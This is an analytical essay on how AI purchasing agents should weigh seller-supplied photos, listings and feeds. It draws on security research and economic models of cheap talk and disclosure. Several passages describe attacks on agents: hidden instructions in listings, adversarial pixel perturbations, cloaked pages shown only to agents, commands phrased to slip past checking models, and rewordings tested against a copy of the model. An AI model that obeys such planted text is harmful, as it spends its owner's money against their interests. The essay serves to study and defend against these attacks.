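# Should AI Purchasing Agents Treat Seller-Provided Media as Adversarial Evidence?

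## What purchasing agents see and who supplies it

A purchasing agent is an AI system that searches, compares, negotiates or buys on behalf of a person or firm. It may be a chatbot that suggests headphones, a program that operates a web browser and fills a shopping basket, or a company's software for comparing suppliers' quotations. The agent works from material about the offer, and much of that material is seller media, meaning images, video, text and documents from the party who gains if the offer sells. Like human buyers, agents must decide how far to believe this material, but they also have some weaknesses of their own. For example, a language model can mistake a sentence in a listing for a command.

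Suppose a person asks an agent to find a used mirrorless camera with an undamaged sensor (the chip that records the picture) for under $700. The agent opens a marketplace listing and reads the following.

| What the agent reads | Who made it | Who chose to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Title, description, asking price | Seller | Seller |
| Condition grade ("excellent") | Seller, from the marketplace's menu | Seller |
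| Photographs, and a video of the shutter firing | Seller, or a stranger whose pictures the seller copied | Seller |
| Scanned repair invoice | Repair shop | Seller |
| Technical specifications | Manufacturer | Seller or marketplace |
| Answers to the agent's questions | Seller, or the seller's own AI agent | Seller |
| Reviews of the seller | Earlier buyers | Marketplace |
| "Trusted seller" badge, returns guarantee | Marketplace | Marketplace |

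The repair invoice is seller media even though the repair shop has no stake in the sale, because the seller chose it and may have withheld another that mentions a scratched sensor. The marketplace usually takes a commission, so it also gains from a sale, although it loses if disappointed buyers stop coming back. Nothing in the table comes from someone the buyer sent to inspect the camera.

### Three ways of reading an offer

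A purchasing agent works from a screenshot of a listing, the page's underlying structure, or a product feed that the merchant uploads. Each gives the seller a different kind of control.

A screenshot goes to a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers or acts on them. The agent then sees roughly what a person would, including the photographs and any text printed inside them. Kulikowski and More, in *Build agent-friendly websites*, a guide for web developers, note that agents can use colour, size and proximity to judge what is important on a page. A seller who controls the page's design therefore controls some of the emphasis. The guide also describes screenshots as slow and expensive to analyse, and better as a backup for pages with a confusing structure.

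Page structure means either the page's HTML code or its accessibility tree, which is a summary of headings, buttons, links and labels that browsers produce for screen readers. *TimeWarp* (2026), a test of web agents, shows one wiki home page as tagged code, as a numbered list of headings and links, and as a picture. These versions can contain different information. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent reading the code may receive text that the page hides from human visitors, places off-screen or makes hard to notice. The researchers built a quiz page on which the code behind each answer button conflicted with the words on it, so that an agent's click would show which version it had followed. A seller can use the same method to give people one message and agents another.

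An agent that reads only a page's structure also misses the photographs, receiving just their web addresses and whatever captions the seller wrote. *SimGym* (2026), a system that simulates shoppers so that online stores can test changes to their sites, describes an agent that perceives pages through the accessibility tree and was asked to buy a premium-quality collectible figure. It chose a "Premium Crystal Wing Dragon" at $33.18, reasoning that the item "is presented as a premium edition", offered refined craftsmanship and cost more than the shop's cheap mystery packs. The shop had supplied the name and set both prices. The agent could not see the figure's surface and treated the seller's presentation as proof of quality.

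A product feed replaces the web page with a file that the merchant submits, with one row per item, and the agent's operator searches the rows. OpenAI's *Product feed schema* requires nine basic fields, including title, description, brand, main image, availability and price, and suggests up to 5,000 characters for the description. Condition is optional, but OpenAI may treat an item as new if the field is blank, so it tells merchants to always specify when goods are used or refurbished. The optional review count and average star rating also come from the merchant's file, which doesn't include the reviews themselves. These figures look like the judgment of past customers, but the seller reports them, whereas the rating on a marketplace page comes from the marketplace.

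According to Kulikowski and More, modern agents combine several of these readings and check them against each other. This helps an agent find the right button, but it helps much less in determining whether the camera works, because the same seller may have supplied the picture, the code and the feed, in which case their agreement shows only that the seller has been consistent.

Websites can also gather information about the agents that visit them. Kang and colleagues logged how six agent systems connected to a website and moved around it, then trained a simple classifier on the traces. Under their test conditions, it distinguished the six from one another, from human visitors and from ordinary crawlers with 100% accuracy. They mention that some websites already serve misleading content to the bots they detect. A shop could use the same technique to show an agent a different page from the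 one it shows the agent's owner.

Conversation reveals even more about the buyer. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), a buyer agent shopped for headphones on behalf of described consumers, such as a travelling consultant, with no budget stated. A second model then read the dialogue and estimated the most the consumer would pay. Its estimates rose almost dollar for dollar with the true values, which ranged from $50 to $500, and were off by $48 on average. When the buyer agent was given a numeric budget and told to keep it secret, the estimates rose only about 21 cents per dollar. A seller can thus learn a lot about the buyer before deciding which photographs to send and what price to ask.

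### What agents do for buyers at the end of 2026

For now, agents advise shoppers much more often than they place orders. Manic (2026) reports in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* that more than half of shoppers used AI to choose what to buy on Black Friday 2026, while agents placed about one order in 6,150. Wahba (2026) cites survey findings in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task and 23% trust it to handle a transaction.

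On 13 November OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay without access to the user's card details. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), it is available at first only to Pro subscribers in the United States and requires a security check for every purchase. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that users review the items and the total before approving, though OpenAI aims to give agents more control over time. Retailers are divided on whether to admit outside agents. Amazon blocks them, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

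Human approval at the last step offers limited protection against seller media. The agent has already discarded the other listings, and the person approving the camera sees the same photographs that led the agent to choose it. Several of the most heavily used assistants belong to shops, so they work for both the customer and a company that profits when the customer buys. Wahba cites an estimate by the consulting firm Kearney that Amazon's assistant supported $12 billion in additional sales in a year.

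Agents also often misunderstand their own customers. Visa (2026) ran 22 models three times on each of 15 shopping problems. To pass, a model had to draw out all the customer's requirements in conversation and then make the right decision, which could be to buy nothing. The models passed 57.2% of runs, and 54% of the failed runs still ended in a purchase, so about 23% of all runs ended in a purchase the model had not properly justified. Visa did not score how well the models resisted sellers, so dishonest listings are a further hazard.

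Some purchasing tasks depend on pictures. The 45 shopping tasks in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) include finding a product that matches a visual description and choosing one by what its image shows. An agent that shortlists flats or hotel rooms relies even more on images, which the landlord or hotel selected. In company procurement, the agent works mostly from documents that the supplier assembles, such as data sheets, test certificates and references from past clients.

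### Four ways seller media can mislead

The camera listing could lead the agent astray through a hidden instruction, an adversarial perturbation, a flattering but accurate presentation, or a false depiction.

A hidden instruction is a form of prompt injection, in which an agent reads text or image content as data but obeys it as an instruction. The seller might use white text on a white background to tell any AI system to rank this camera above all others. The defence is to stop the agent from obeying text in a listing and to limit what it can do without asking its owner.

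An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixels, too small for people to notice, computed to change a model's output. The seller's photograph looks the same to a human visitor, but the model rates the camera as more desirable. The defense has to be in the model or in how the image is handled. For instance, compressing the picture before the model reads it may destroy the perturbation. Perturbations and hidden instructions interfere with the agent's reading of the offer, and the seller of a good camera can use them as easily as the seller of a bad one.

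A seller can flatter a camera without saying anything false. The seller might photograph it in soft daylight from its better side, open with "owned by a careful professional", and mention the scratched base plate in the last line. Forgery detection can't catch this because nothing is forged. An agent can instead check every listing against the same fixed questions and allow for the fact that the seller chose what to show.

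A false depiction shows or states something untrue. The seller might post a picture of a different camera, or edit a photo to hide a scratch on the sensor. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market in which AI agents for customers deal with AI agents for businesses, tested sales tactics that included invented credentials such as "Michelin Guide featured". To guard against false depictions, an agent needs evidence from outside the listing, or evidence that a lying seller would struggle to produce.

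A defence against one of these can miss the others. A filter for hidden commands will pass a stolen photograph, and proof that a photograph came straight from the seller's phone doesn't show what the seller kept out of the frame.

### How much a seller's evidence should count

Probability theory has a standard measure for the weight of evidence. The likelihood ratio says how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

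likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim true) ÷ P(evidence | claim false)

An agent starts with prior odds on the claim and updates them by multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four in five cameras of this type have a clean sensor, so the prior odds are 4 to 1. Sellers with a clean sensor post a photograph of it 90% of the time. Let *d* be the share of sellers with a scratched sensor who are willing to deceive. These sellers post a photograph of a different, clean sensor 90% of the time, and the honest ones never do. The likelihood ratio of a clean-sensor photograph is then 0.9 ÷ (0.9 × *d*), or 1 ÷ *d*.

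Interested testimony is a statement from someone who gains if it is believed. An agent that treats the photograph as interested testimony discounts it for the seller's motive but does not ignore it, and estimates *d* from what it knows about sellers. If a third of sellers with scratched sensors would cheat, the ratio is 3, the odds of a clean sensor rise to 12 to 1, and the probability rises from 80% to about 92%.

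An agent that treats evidence as adversarial assumes that the supplier chose or made it to mislead, and gives it weight only to the extent that a dishonest supplier could not have produced it. In the formula, this means setting *d* to 1, which lowers the ratio to 1, so the photograph does not change the probability. Evidence that is hard to fake still counts. For example, the agent could make up a code and ask the seller for a new photograph of the sensor beside a handwritten copy of it. Suppose all sellers with scratched sensors try to fake this photograph but only 5% succeed, while 90% of sellers with clean sensors provide it. The ratio is then 18, and the probability that the sensor is clean rises to almost 99%.

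The two readings also differ when a listing has no sensor photograph. If a third of the sellers with scratched sensors cheat, a missing photograph is a bad sign, and the probability of a clean sensor drops to about 36%. If all of them cheat, a missing photograph carries no information, because sellers with scratched sensors would post one as readily as anyone else. An agent that assumes the worst about sellers' photographs therefore learns less from missing ones.

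This arithmetic assumes that the agent is still weighing the evidence. A hidden instruction or a perturbation can corrupt how the agent weighs evidence, and no choice of *d* can fix that. For flattery and false depiction, much of the disagreement is about how large *d* is, whether an agent can estimate it, and whether anyone can make it smaller.

One position is that an agent should treat seller media as adversarial evidence and give a claim no credit until it is confirmed by a check the seller could not have rigged. A second is that the agent should treat seller media as testimony from an interested party and discount it in proportion to what the seller gains from being believed. The third is that institutions should use media authentication, platform checks and legal liability to make deception rare enough that an agent can accept most listings as they stand.

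## The case for assuming the worst about seller media

The case for treating seller media as adversarial evidence draws on computer security and economics. Security engineers worry about listings that hijack an agent. Economists have shown why an agent that reads a listing correctly may still have reason to believe very little of it.

### Untrusted input

Security engineers assume that anything a stranger can write may be hostile. A bank's website lets customers type anything into the "name" box, so the bank's programmers make sure the software never runs that text as a command. They would do this even if nearly all customers were honest, because anyone can fill in the box and one successful attack may be enough to do harm. A marketplace listing is similar, because the seller fills it in and the agent that reads it can spend its owner's money.

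*AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, extends this thinking to the whole web. It defines an agent trap as content in a web page or other digital resource that someone has engineered to misdirect or exploit a visiting AI agent. The attacker changes what the model reads rather than the model itself. The paper names covert product endorsement as one possible motive.

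Franklin and colleagues sort traps for AI agents into six classes, two of which bear directly on shopping. Content injection hides commands in a page's code or in an image's pixels. Semantic manipulation uses wording, such as calling a product "the industry-standard solution", to tilt the agent's conclusion without giving a command. The other classes target an agent's memory, its actions, groups of agents, and the person supervising. Franklin has written that every type has a documented proof of concept, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI*, but the paper describes the traps for groups and supervisors as more theoretical. The evidence on hidden commands is firmer. The paper cites an experiment on 280 web pages in which instructions hidden in the code changed models' summaries in 15% to 29% of cases.

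A fixed filter offers limited protection because attackers can test their work against it. Franklin and colleagues describe websites that show a clean page to a security scanner and a doctored one to the real visitor. They also describe commands phrased as a training exercise so that a second model checking the first will let them through. PYMNTS's *The Web Is Gaslighting AI Agents and Nobody Can Tell* reports that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks have found malicious sites that split or encode commands to pass automated checks but keep them readable to the agent.

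The problem is worse when many buyers use the same model. A misleading photograph fools some human shoppers and not others, but Franklin and colleagues warn that agents with similar training and architecture are likely to react alike. One of their examples is a fabricated headline that prompts trading agents to sell all at once, and the same reasoning applies to listings. Suppose that a random rewording of a listing has a 1% chance of steering a particular model. A seller who tries 300 rewordings on their own copy of the model has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then show it to every buyer whose agent runs on that model.

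This calculation treats the 300 attempts as independent and assumes that a trick that works on the seller's copy also works on buyers' agents. The real yield would be lower because buyers give their agents different instructions and models' answers vary from run to run. Still, an attack success rate averaged over random attempts understates what a patient seller can achieve. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic considers even a 1% success rate a significant risk at enterprise scale.

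Franklin and colleagues propose more than a filter. Developers would expose models to adversarial examples during training. While an agent runs, one tool would assess a source's credibility before its content reaches the agent, another would scan for hidden instructions, and a monitor would suspend the agent if its behaviour shifted suddenly. The researchers also propose web standards for sites to declare content meant for AI, reputation scores for domains, and citations that users can check. They want regulators to distinguish content that an agent misreads from content built to take control of it, and they call for standard tests, which many of the trap types still lack.

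None of these proposals requires an agent to disbelieve every seller. Judging a source's credibility is, if anything, closer to discounting seller media than to assuming the worst about it. The security argument gives a strong reason never to follow instructions in a listing, but an agent that ignores them can still be misled by a seller's photograph of someone else's camera.

### Why "excellent condition" carries no information

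Cheap talk is a claim that takes no effort to make and that the listener cannot check. A seller's claim that an item is in "excellent condition" is cheap talk until there are photos or video to check it against.

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows a number, such as a product's quality, and sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender reveals only a range that contains the number. Messages convey more when the two sides' preferences are closer.

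For example, suppose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, the seller wants the buyer to overestimate it by one point, and each side's loss grows with the square of its error. The seller can then credibly convey at most whether quality is above or below 3. If the seller wants an overestimate of 2.5 points or more, no message is credible.

Most sellers want the highest estimate they can get, whatever the truth is. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, study senders of this kind, including salespeople. They show that every message such a sender uses in equilibrium must bring the same payoff. If "excellent" sold more cameras than "fair", owners of fair cameras would also write "excellent" until the word no longer helped. If every seller writes "excellent", owners of bad cameras are as likely to use it as owners of good ones, so its likelihood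 ratio is 1.

An important exception to this argument is that an openly biased expert can still make credible comparisons, as *Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008) shows. A shop that earns the same on each of its five cameras has no reason to lie about which one is best, though it has a strong reason to exaggerate how good that one is. Lipnowski and Ravid find that when a seller cares only about making a sale, and its products look equally promising beforehand, it can do no better with cheap talk than to name the best one.

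A seller's comparison of two products is less informative when the seller earns a higher commission on one, but it still has some value. Lipnowski and Ravid use the example of a think tank that prefers one reform to another, and the same arithmetic applies to a camera shop. Suppose the shop earns $20 on camera A and $40 on camera B, and knows which one is good. The buyer thinks each is equally likely to be the good one and won't buy a camera unless at least 75% sure it's good. If the buyer believed every recommendation, the shop would always recommend B.

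Now suppose the shop recommends B whenever B is good, and also a third of the time when A is good. A buyer who hears "B" is then 75% sure that B is good, is indifferent between buying and leaving, and buys half the time. The shop therefore expects $20 from recommending B. It also gets $20 from recommending A, because it does so only when A is good and the buyer fully believes it. The shop therefore has no reason to deviate. An agent that ignored everything the shop said would lose the information in these recommendations, but to use it the agent has to know which camera earns the shop more.

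### Ten sellers and a suspicious buyer

Sellers become more informative when they have evidence that they can withhold but cannot fake. Economists call this verifiable disclosure. The usual starting points are two 1981 papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. Milgrom imagines a salesman who can report or conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but cannot misreport them, perhaps because a demonstration would expose the lie or because the law forbids it.

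Suppose ten sellers offer the same model of camera, with quality scores of 1, 2 and so on up to 10. Each has a test report that shows the true score. Nobody can forge a report, and showing one is free. The buyer's agent will pay $100 for each point of quality it expects.

An agent that assumes the worst about silence offers $100 to any seller who shows no report. The seller of the 10 can get $1,000 by showing the report, the seller of the 9 can get $900, and so on down to the seller of the 2, who can get $200. Only the seller of the 1 has nothing to gain, so all the others disclose, and the agent's assumption about the silent seller is correct.

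An agent that starts by treating silent sellers as average, and revises its offer as sellers respond, would also come to assume the worst about silent sellers, but more slowly.

| Round | Still silent | Offer to silent sellers | Sellers who now show their reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 | $550 | 6 to 10 |
| 2 | 1 to 5 | $300 | 4 and 5 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | $200 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | $150 | 2 |
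| 5 | 1 | $100 | None |

In each round, the better sellers leave the silent group because its average quality lowers the price they can get. Their departure lowers the average again, in a process economists call unravelling.

Milgrom proves the general result without going through rounds. Any seller can disclose everything, so no seller accepts less than the price its full disclosure would bring. A rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so if no seller gets less than its full-disclosure price, no seller can get more. Every seller therefore gets its full-disclosure price.

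The same suspicion discourages vague claims. If a seller reports that a camera scores "at least 6", a suspicious buyer treats it as a 6, so the seller of an 8 has a reason to be precise. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer infers that everything left out is no better than the worst thing shown. If a listing has room for photographs of only three of a camera's ten parts, a suspicious agent can conclude that the other seven look no better than the least impressive of the three. A seller can hide less from an agent that can read fifty documents than from a shopper who reads three.

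### What unravelling requires

Unravelling depends on evidence that sellers cannot fake, on cheap disclosure, and on a buyer who knows what each seller could have shown.

Suppose that a test report costs $250 and the agent offers $100 to silent sellers. The seller of the 3 would gain only $200 by disclosing, so that seller stays silent, as do the sellers of the 1 and the 2. Their cameras are worth $200 on average, so the agent undervalues them. The seller of the 4 pays $250 to raise the price by $300, although the test does not improve the camera. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2009), an article on the same theory, examines whether sellers test too little or too much when testing is costly. A very strict agent may push sellers to pay for proof that is worth less to buyers than it costs.

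Milgrom acknowledges that his model is extreme in how much the buyer knows, since the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". In a real marketplace, some sellers never had their camera tested. Suppose this is true of half the sellers at each quality level, and the agent can't tell which ones. Showing a report is free again, but sellers with reports of 1 to 4 now withhold them to pass as untested, and the cameras offered without a report average about 4.6. An agent that still assumes each of these is a 1 offers $100 for cameras worth about $460 on average, and so turns away honest sellers who have no report.

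*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows that a strategically sophisticated buyer who is well informed about the relevant facts and the sellers' preferences may not need competition between sellers to get the full truth. For a naive or poorly informed buyer, competition is generally not enough, although it can help when the interested parties are sufficiently opposed. Two people selling cameras are rivals, but each usually praises their own camera and cannot inspect the other's. Giving a gullible agent more listings may therefore help it less than teaching it what a complete listing contains.

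### When anyone can generate the picture

Like a test report, a photograph was once something a seller could withhold but not easily fake, because a convincing fake took skill or a similar item in better condition. Image generators have made such fakes much easier to produce. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) analyses a sender who uses both free messages and messages that are costly to falsify. As the cost of falsifying shrinks, the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk, in which all messages are free.

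In the example, suppose each seller can perfectly forge a report showing a 10. They all do, and the reports become useless. The agent again has only the average of 5.5 to go on, so it offers everyone $550. If sellers won't accept less than $80 per point of quality, the sellers of the 7, 8, 9 and 10 leave. The remaining cameras average 3.5, so the offer drops to $350 and the sellers of the 5 and 6 leave as well. This continues until only the seller of the 1 remains. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the market for used cars, in which owners of good cars keep them if the going price is too low. If nobody could forge the reports, the same ten sellers would have revealed their cameras' quality, starting with the seller of the 10 and working down.

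Once every seller can fake a photograph, the agent also learns nothing from a missing one. An agent that gave no credit for photographs but penalised their absence would be inconsistent, and it would mark down honest sellers for not supplying something it would have ignored.

The adversarial reading therefore requires the agent to rank evidence by how hard it is to fake, and to update the ranking as forgery gets easier. A new photograph of the item beside a code the agent has just made up may be good evidence today, but only while sellers find such images hard to generate. Confirmation from the repair shop that it issued the invoice is stronger, if the agent finds the shop's contact details itself. A warranty can also be evidence, because the seller of a faulty camera expects to pay out on it more often. A longer or more enthusiastic description adds no evidence, because sellers' AI agents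 can produce one with almost no effort.

### People are too trusting of silence

Even where evidence is verifiable, human buyers often fail to infer that withheld information is unfavourable. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this inference in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then acted. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, at least without repeated feedback.

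Receivers' actions were closely related to their stated beliefs, which suggests that many misjudged what silence meant, rather than suspecting correctly and failing to act on it. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly related to how much the senders withheld. In the camera example, a shopper who treats silence as a 4 pays $400 for cameras that are worth $200 on average when their sellers stay silent, and sellers who have correctly guessed this mistake have no reason to say more.

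Feedback matters in ordinary shopping because someone who buys a used camera every six years gets little practice in interpreting missing photographs. A column on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, discusses the experiment and recommends that policymakers help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

Supporters of the adversarial reading can reply that an agent need not learn this from experience, because its developer can give it a list of what the seller of a used camera could easily show, such as the sensor, the shutter count, and any repair invoices. For each item missing from the listing, the agent would assume the worst value consistent with the rest of the listing. It would apply this rule on every purchase, whereas a human buyer might get tired of asking or feel embarrassed to ask. The developer would still need to build in the rule and test it. The *SimGym*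 shopper had no such rule and accepted a product's name and price as proof of quality.

The experiment gives some reason to think that sellers would respond. If senders withhold less when they expect more suspicion, an agent that sellers know to be strict should get more evidence from them than one whose scepticism is hidden. Buyers can benefit here from sharing one model. A seller has little reason to photograph a camera's sensor for one fussy customer, but has good reason to if half the agents visiting the marketplace will assume that an unseen sensor is scratched. This works only if sellers know what the agents want to see and can supply it at reasonable cost.

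## The case for discounting seller media in proportion to motive

An agent that believes sellers only when they provide proof loses any information that honest sellers' unproven photographs and descriptions could have given it. The second position is that the agent should instead treat seller media as testimony from an interested party, and believe it less the more the seller would gain from deception.

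Psychologists use the term "motivational vigilance" for adjusting trust in a source according to its motives. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that when some sources are reliable and others deceptive, "neither blind trust nor complete dismissal supports adaptive inference".

### How courts came to hear interested witnesses

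English courts once refused to hear some witnesses who had an interest in the case. The Lord Chancellor told Parliament in March 1842 that a direct interest of one shilling barred a witness, while an only son who expected to inherit an estate worth £20,000 a year could testify in his father's lawsuit. Lord Denman, who had introduced a bill to abolish the rule, wanted courts to hear such witnesses and let the jury decide what their evidence was worth. He wanted to admit even convicted perjurers, because silencing them punished the innocent party who needed their evidence. In 1843, the Solicitor-General complained in Parliament that the rule shut out interested witnesses where courts most wanted to hear them. The *Evidence Act, 1843* ended the exclusion.

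A seller, however, is more like a party to the lawsuit than a witness with a stake in it, and the reformers were warier of parties. Lord Campbell had sometimes examined parties while serving as an arbitrator and always regretted it, because people swearing for themselves said whatever served them best. Courts can also put a witness under oath and allow cross-examination, so the precedent is most useful where a seller faces similar pressure to tell the truth.

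### A formula for motive

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, work out how far an ideal listener should believe a speaker with mixed motives. The speaker gives some weight to the listener's interests and the rest to their own:

R_Joint(a) = λ × R_L(a) + (1 − λ) × R_S(a)

Here *a* is an action the listener might take, such as buying a particular camera. R_L(a) is what the listener gains from it, R_S(a) is what the speaker gains, and R_Joint(a) is the weighted total. The speaker's benevolence, λ, runs from 0 (cares only about themselves) to 1 (cares only about the listener). The speaker then chooses what to say:

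P_S(u) ∝ exp{ β × Σ R_Joint(a) × π(a | u) }

P_S(u) is the probability that the speaker makes statement *u*, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The sum Σ runs over all the actions open to the listener, and π(a | u) is the probability that a naive listener responds to *u* with action *a*. The number β measures how reliably the speaker picks the statement that best serves their aims. At β = 0 they speak at random. Finally, a vigilant listener reasons back from the statement:

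P_L(R_L | u) ∝ P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ) × P(R_S) × P(R_L) × P(λ)

P_L(R_L | u) is what the listener believes about their own gains after hearing *u*. The last three terms are the listener's prior beliefs about the speaker's gains, their own gains and the speaker's benevolence. If the listener is unsure about the speaker's gains or benevolence, they average over the possibilities.

Suppose again that a shop earns more on camera B than on camera A, and that the buyer thinks each is equally likely to be the good one. The good camera is worth 1 to the buyer and the other 0, while the shop gains 1 from selling B and 0 from selling A. A naive buyer would always follow the shop's recommendation. Let β be 10, the value Oktar and colleagues use in their simulations. If B is good, the shop recommends it almost every time, but if A is good, the recommendation depends on the shop's benevolence.

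| Shop's benevolence (λ) | Chance it recommends B when A is good | Buyer's confidence in B after hearing "B" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost 100% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 88% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 12% | 89% |
| 0.8 | Under 1% | Over 99% |

The buyer's confidence also depends on the shop's incentive. At λ = 0.5, halving the shop's extra gain on B raises that confidence from 67% to 93%, and removing the extra gain raises it to 99%. If the shop recommends A even though it would gain more from B, the buyer can be almost certain that A is good.

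A large gain for the seller doesn't always justify discounting the seller's media heavily. Suppose a shop earns its commission only if the buyer keeps the camera, so it gains 1 from selling the good camera and 0 from selling the other. Even a shop that didn't care about the buyer would then recommend the good camera almost every time.

People seem to reason in roughly this way. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* describes an experiment in which 626 people in the United States judged recommendations for a credit card, a house and a medical prescription. For the credit card, the recommendation came from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who would receive a referral bonus of $0 to $1,000. Participants believed the advice less as the bonus grew, especially when it came from someone they considered selfish. Average answers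 correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99, but a cruder rule that subtracts incentive from benevolence did about as well.

A second experiment, with 555 people, tested the model against the cruder rule. This time the adviser gained when the listener did, for example because they would split the referral bonus. Larger bonuses made people more trusting, as the model predicts and the cruder rule does not. The researchers had explained the shared gains to participants and excluded 83 who did not understand them, so the result shows how people reason when they know the incentives, whereas shoppers often don't know what a seller earns. Wu and colleagues apply the same model to AI and find that language models' judgments match it much more closely in simple scenarios than on real advertisements.

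### A camera and a live video

An agent buying a used camera can also use likelihood ratios directly. In this hypothetical example, 80% of similar listings describe the camera accurately. The agent asks the seller for a live video showing the serial number beside a code the buyer has just chosen.

| Evidence | Honest sellers | Dishonest sellers | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the camera is as described |
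|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studio photograph | Equally often | Equally often | 1 | 80% |
| Seller supplies the video | 60% | 6% | 10 | 98% |
| Seller does not supply it | 40% | 94% | 0.43 | 63% |

The missing video is a bad sign, but four in ten honest sellers don't send one either. Suppose the camera is worth $900 to the buyer if it is as described and $200 if it isn't. On average, a camera with a video is worth about $880 and one without a video about $640. At a price of $700, the agent should buy only with a video. At $600, it could reasonably buy without one, unless the buyer can't afford to risk a $400 loss. An agent that gave unconfirmed claims no credit would value the camera without a video at $200 and refuse it at either price.

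### Which media deserve weight

The live video deserves weight because few dishonest sellers can produce it. A studio photograph is neutral in this example, but a listing that contains nothing else may count against the seller. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) models a speaker who favours the evidence that would most raise the listener's belief in the speaker's desired conclusion. A listener who suspects this can infer from weak evidence that the speaker had nothing stronger. If 30% of honest sellers and 90% of dishonest ones post only a studio photograph, a buyer who was 80% confident that the camera is as described should be 57% confident after seeing such a listing.

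Ordinary photographs can deserve weight when a seller would face consequences for lying. Lewis (2009), in *Asymmetric Information, Adverse Selection and Online Disclosure*, analysed about 82,500 used-car listings on eBay Motors. Most buyers collected the car in person, so they could check many claims before paying, and a material misrepresentation in the listing was fraud. Going from nine photographs to ten was associated with a price about 1.75% higher. Listings that mentioned something "broken" sold for 13.7% less, and those that mentioned "receipts" sold for 13.4% more.

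Lewis also followed dealers who switched to software that made photographs easier to post. These dealers added about ten photographs per listing, and Lewis used the switch to estimate that extra photographs raised prices. The data covered the cars' prices but not their condition, so they show that buyers relied on the photographs but are only indirect evidence that buyers were right to do so.

Jin and Kato (2005), in *Price, Quality and Reputation*, found that eBay buyers should have been more suspicious of sellers' claims about baseball cards that no professional had graded. Buyers paid 33% to 51% more to sellers who claimed high quality. Jin and Kato bought cards from sellers who made bold claims and from sellers who made modest claims or none, then had the cards professionally graded. The bold sellers' cards were no better, and these sellers were more likely to send a counterfeit or nothing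 at all. Buyers could not see worn corners in a blurry scan, and they could rarely return a card that fell short of its description.

Both studies predate AI image generators, but they suggest that an agent should decide separately how much to discount each claim. It should believe "fully working" more readily from a seller who must accept returns than from one who sells "as seen". It should also believe "has 40,000 shutter clicks", which a buyer can check on arrival, more readily than "always handled with care".

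A seller who admits a defect is more believable on that point, because the admission is likely to lower the price. American courts reason similarly. They normally exclude hearsay, meaning a statement someone made outside the trial, but the *Federal Rules of Evidence* make an exception when the speaker is unavailable and the statement was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true.

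In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court limited this exception to the remarks that damage the speaker. Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car driven by Reginald Harris, who admitted knowing about the drugs but said they belonged to Williamson. Justice O'Connor wrote that a confession does not make the speaker's other statements more credible, and that mixing damaging truths with falsehoods is an effective way to lie. Justice Ginsburg and three colleagues would have excluded everything Harris said, because the police had caught him with the drugs and his admissions added little to the case against him.

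An agent can apply both opinions to a listing that reads "small scratch on the base plate, sensor flawless". The scratch is probably real, but admitting it does not support the claim about the sensor. If the scratch is obvious in the photographs, the seller also gave up very little by admitting it.

### What blanket suspicion costs

In the camera example, 80 of every 100 sellers are honest. An agent that insists on the live video avoids about 19 of the 20 dishonest sellers, but it also turns away 32 of the 80 honest ones. Its owner may never notice this loss, because missing out on a good camera doesn't lead to a complaint.

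An agent that rejected every claim would get full marks on a test that contained only false ones. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) describes a fairer design for a related problem, in which a user pushes an AI agent to change its answer. On some questions the agent starts out right and the user is wrong, and on others the reverse is true, so researchers can count both how often the agent wrongly gives in and how often it resists a valid correction. A test of purchasing agents could likewise mix honest and dishonest listings and count good offers refused as well as bad ones accepted.

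Demands for proof can also drive honest sellers out of the market. Lewis gives an example with three equally common types of car.

| Type of car | Worth to its owner | Worth to a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Peach | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| Apple | $1,500 | $1,800 |
| Lemon | $1,000 | $1,100 |

Suppose it costs $400 to prove a car's type. Owners of peaches pay for the proof and sell at a profit. An apple owner who paid for it would be left with $1,400, less than the car is worth to them. Without proof, buyers would offer at most $1,450, the average value of an apple and a lemon, so apple owners leave the market.

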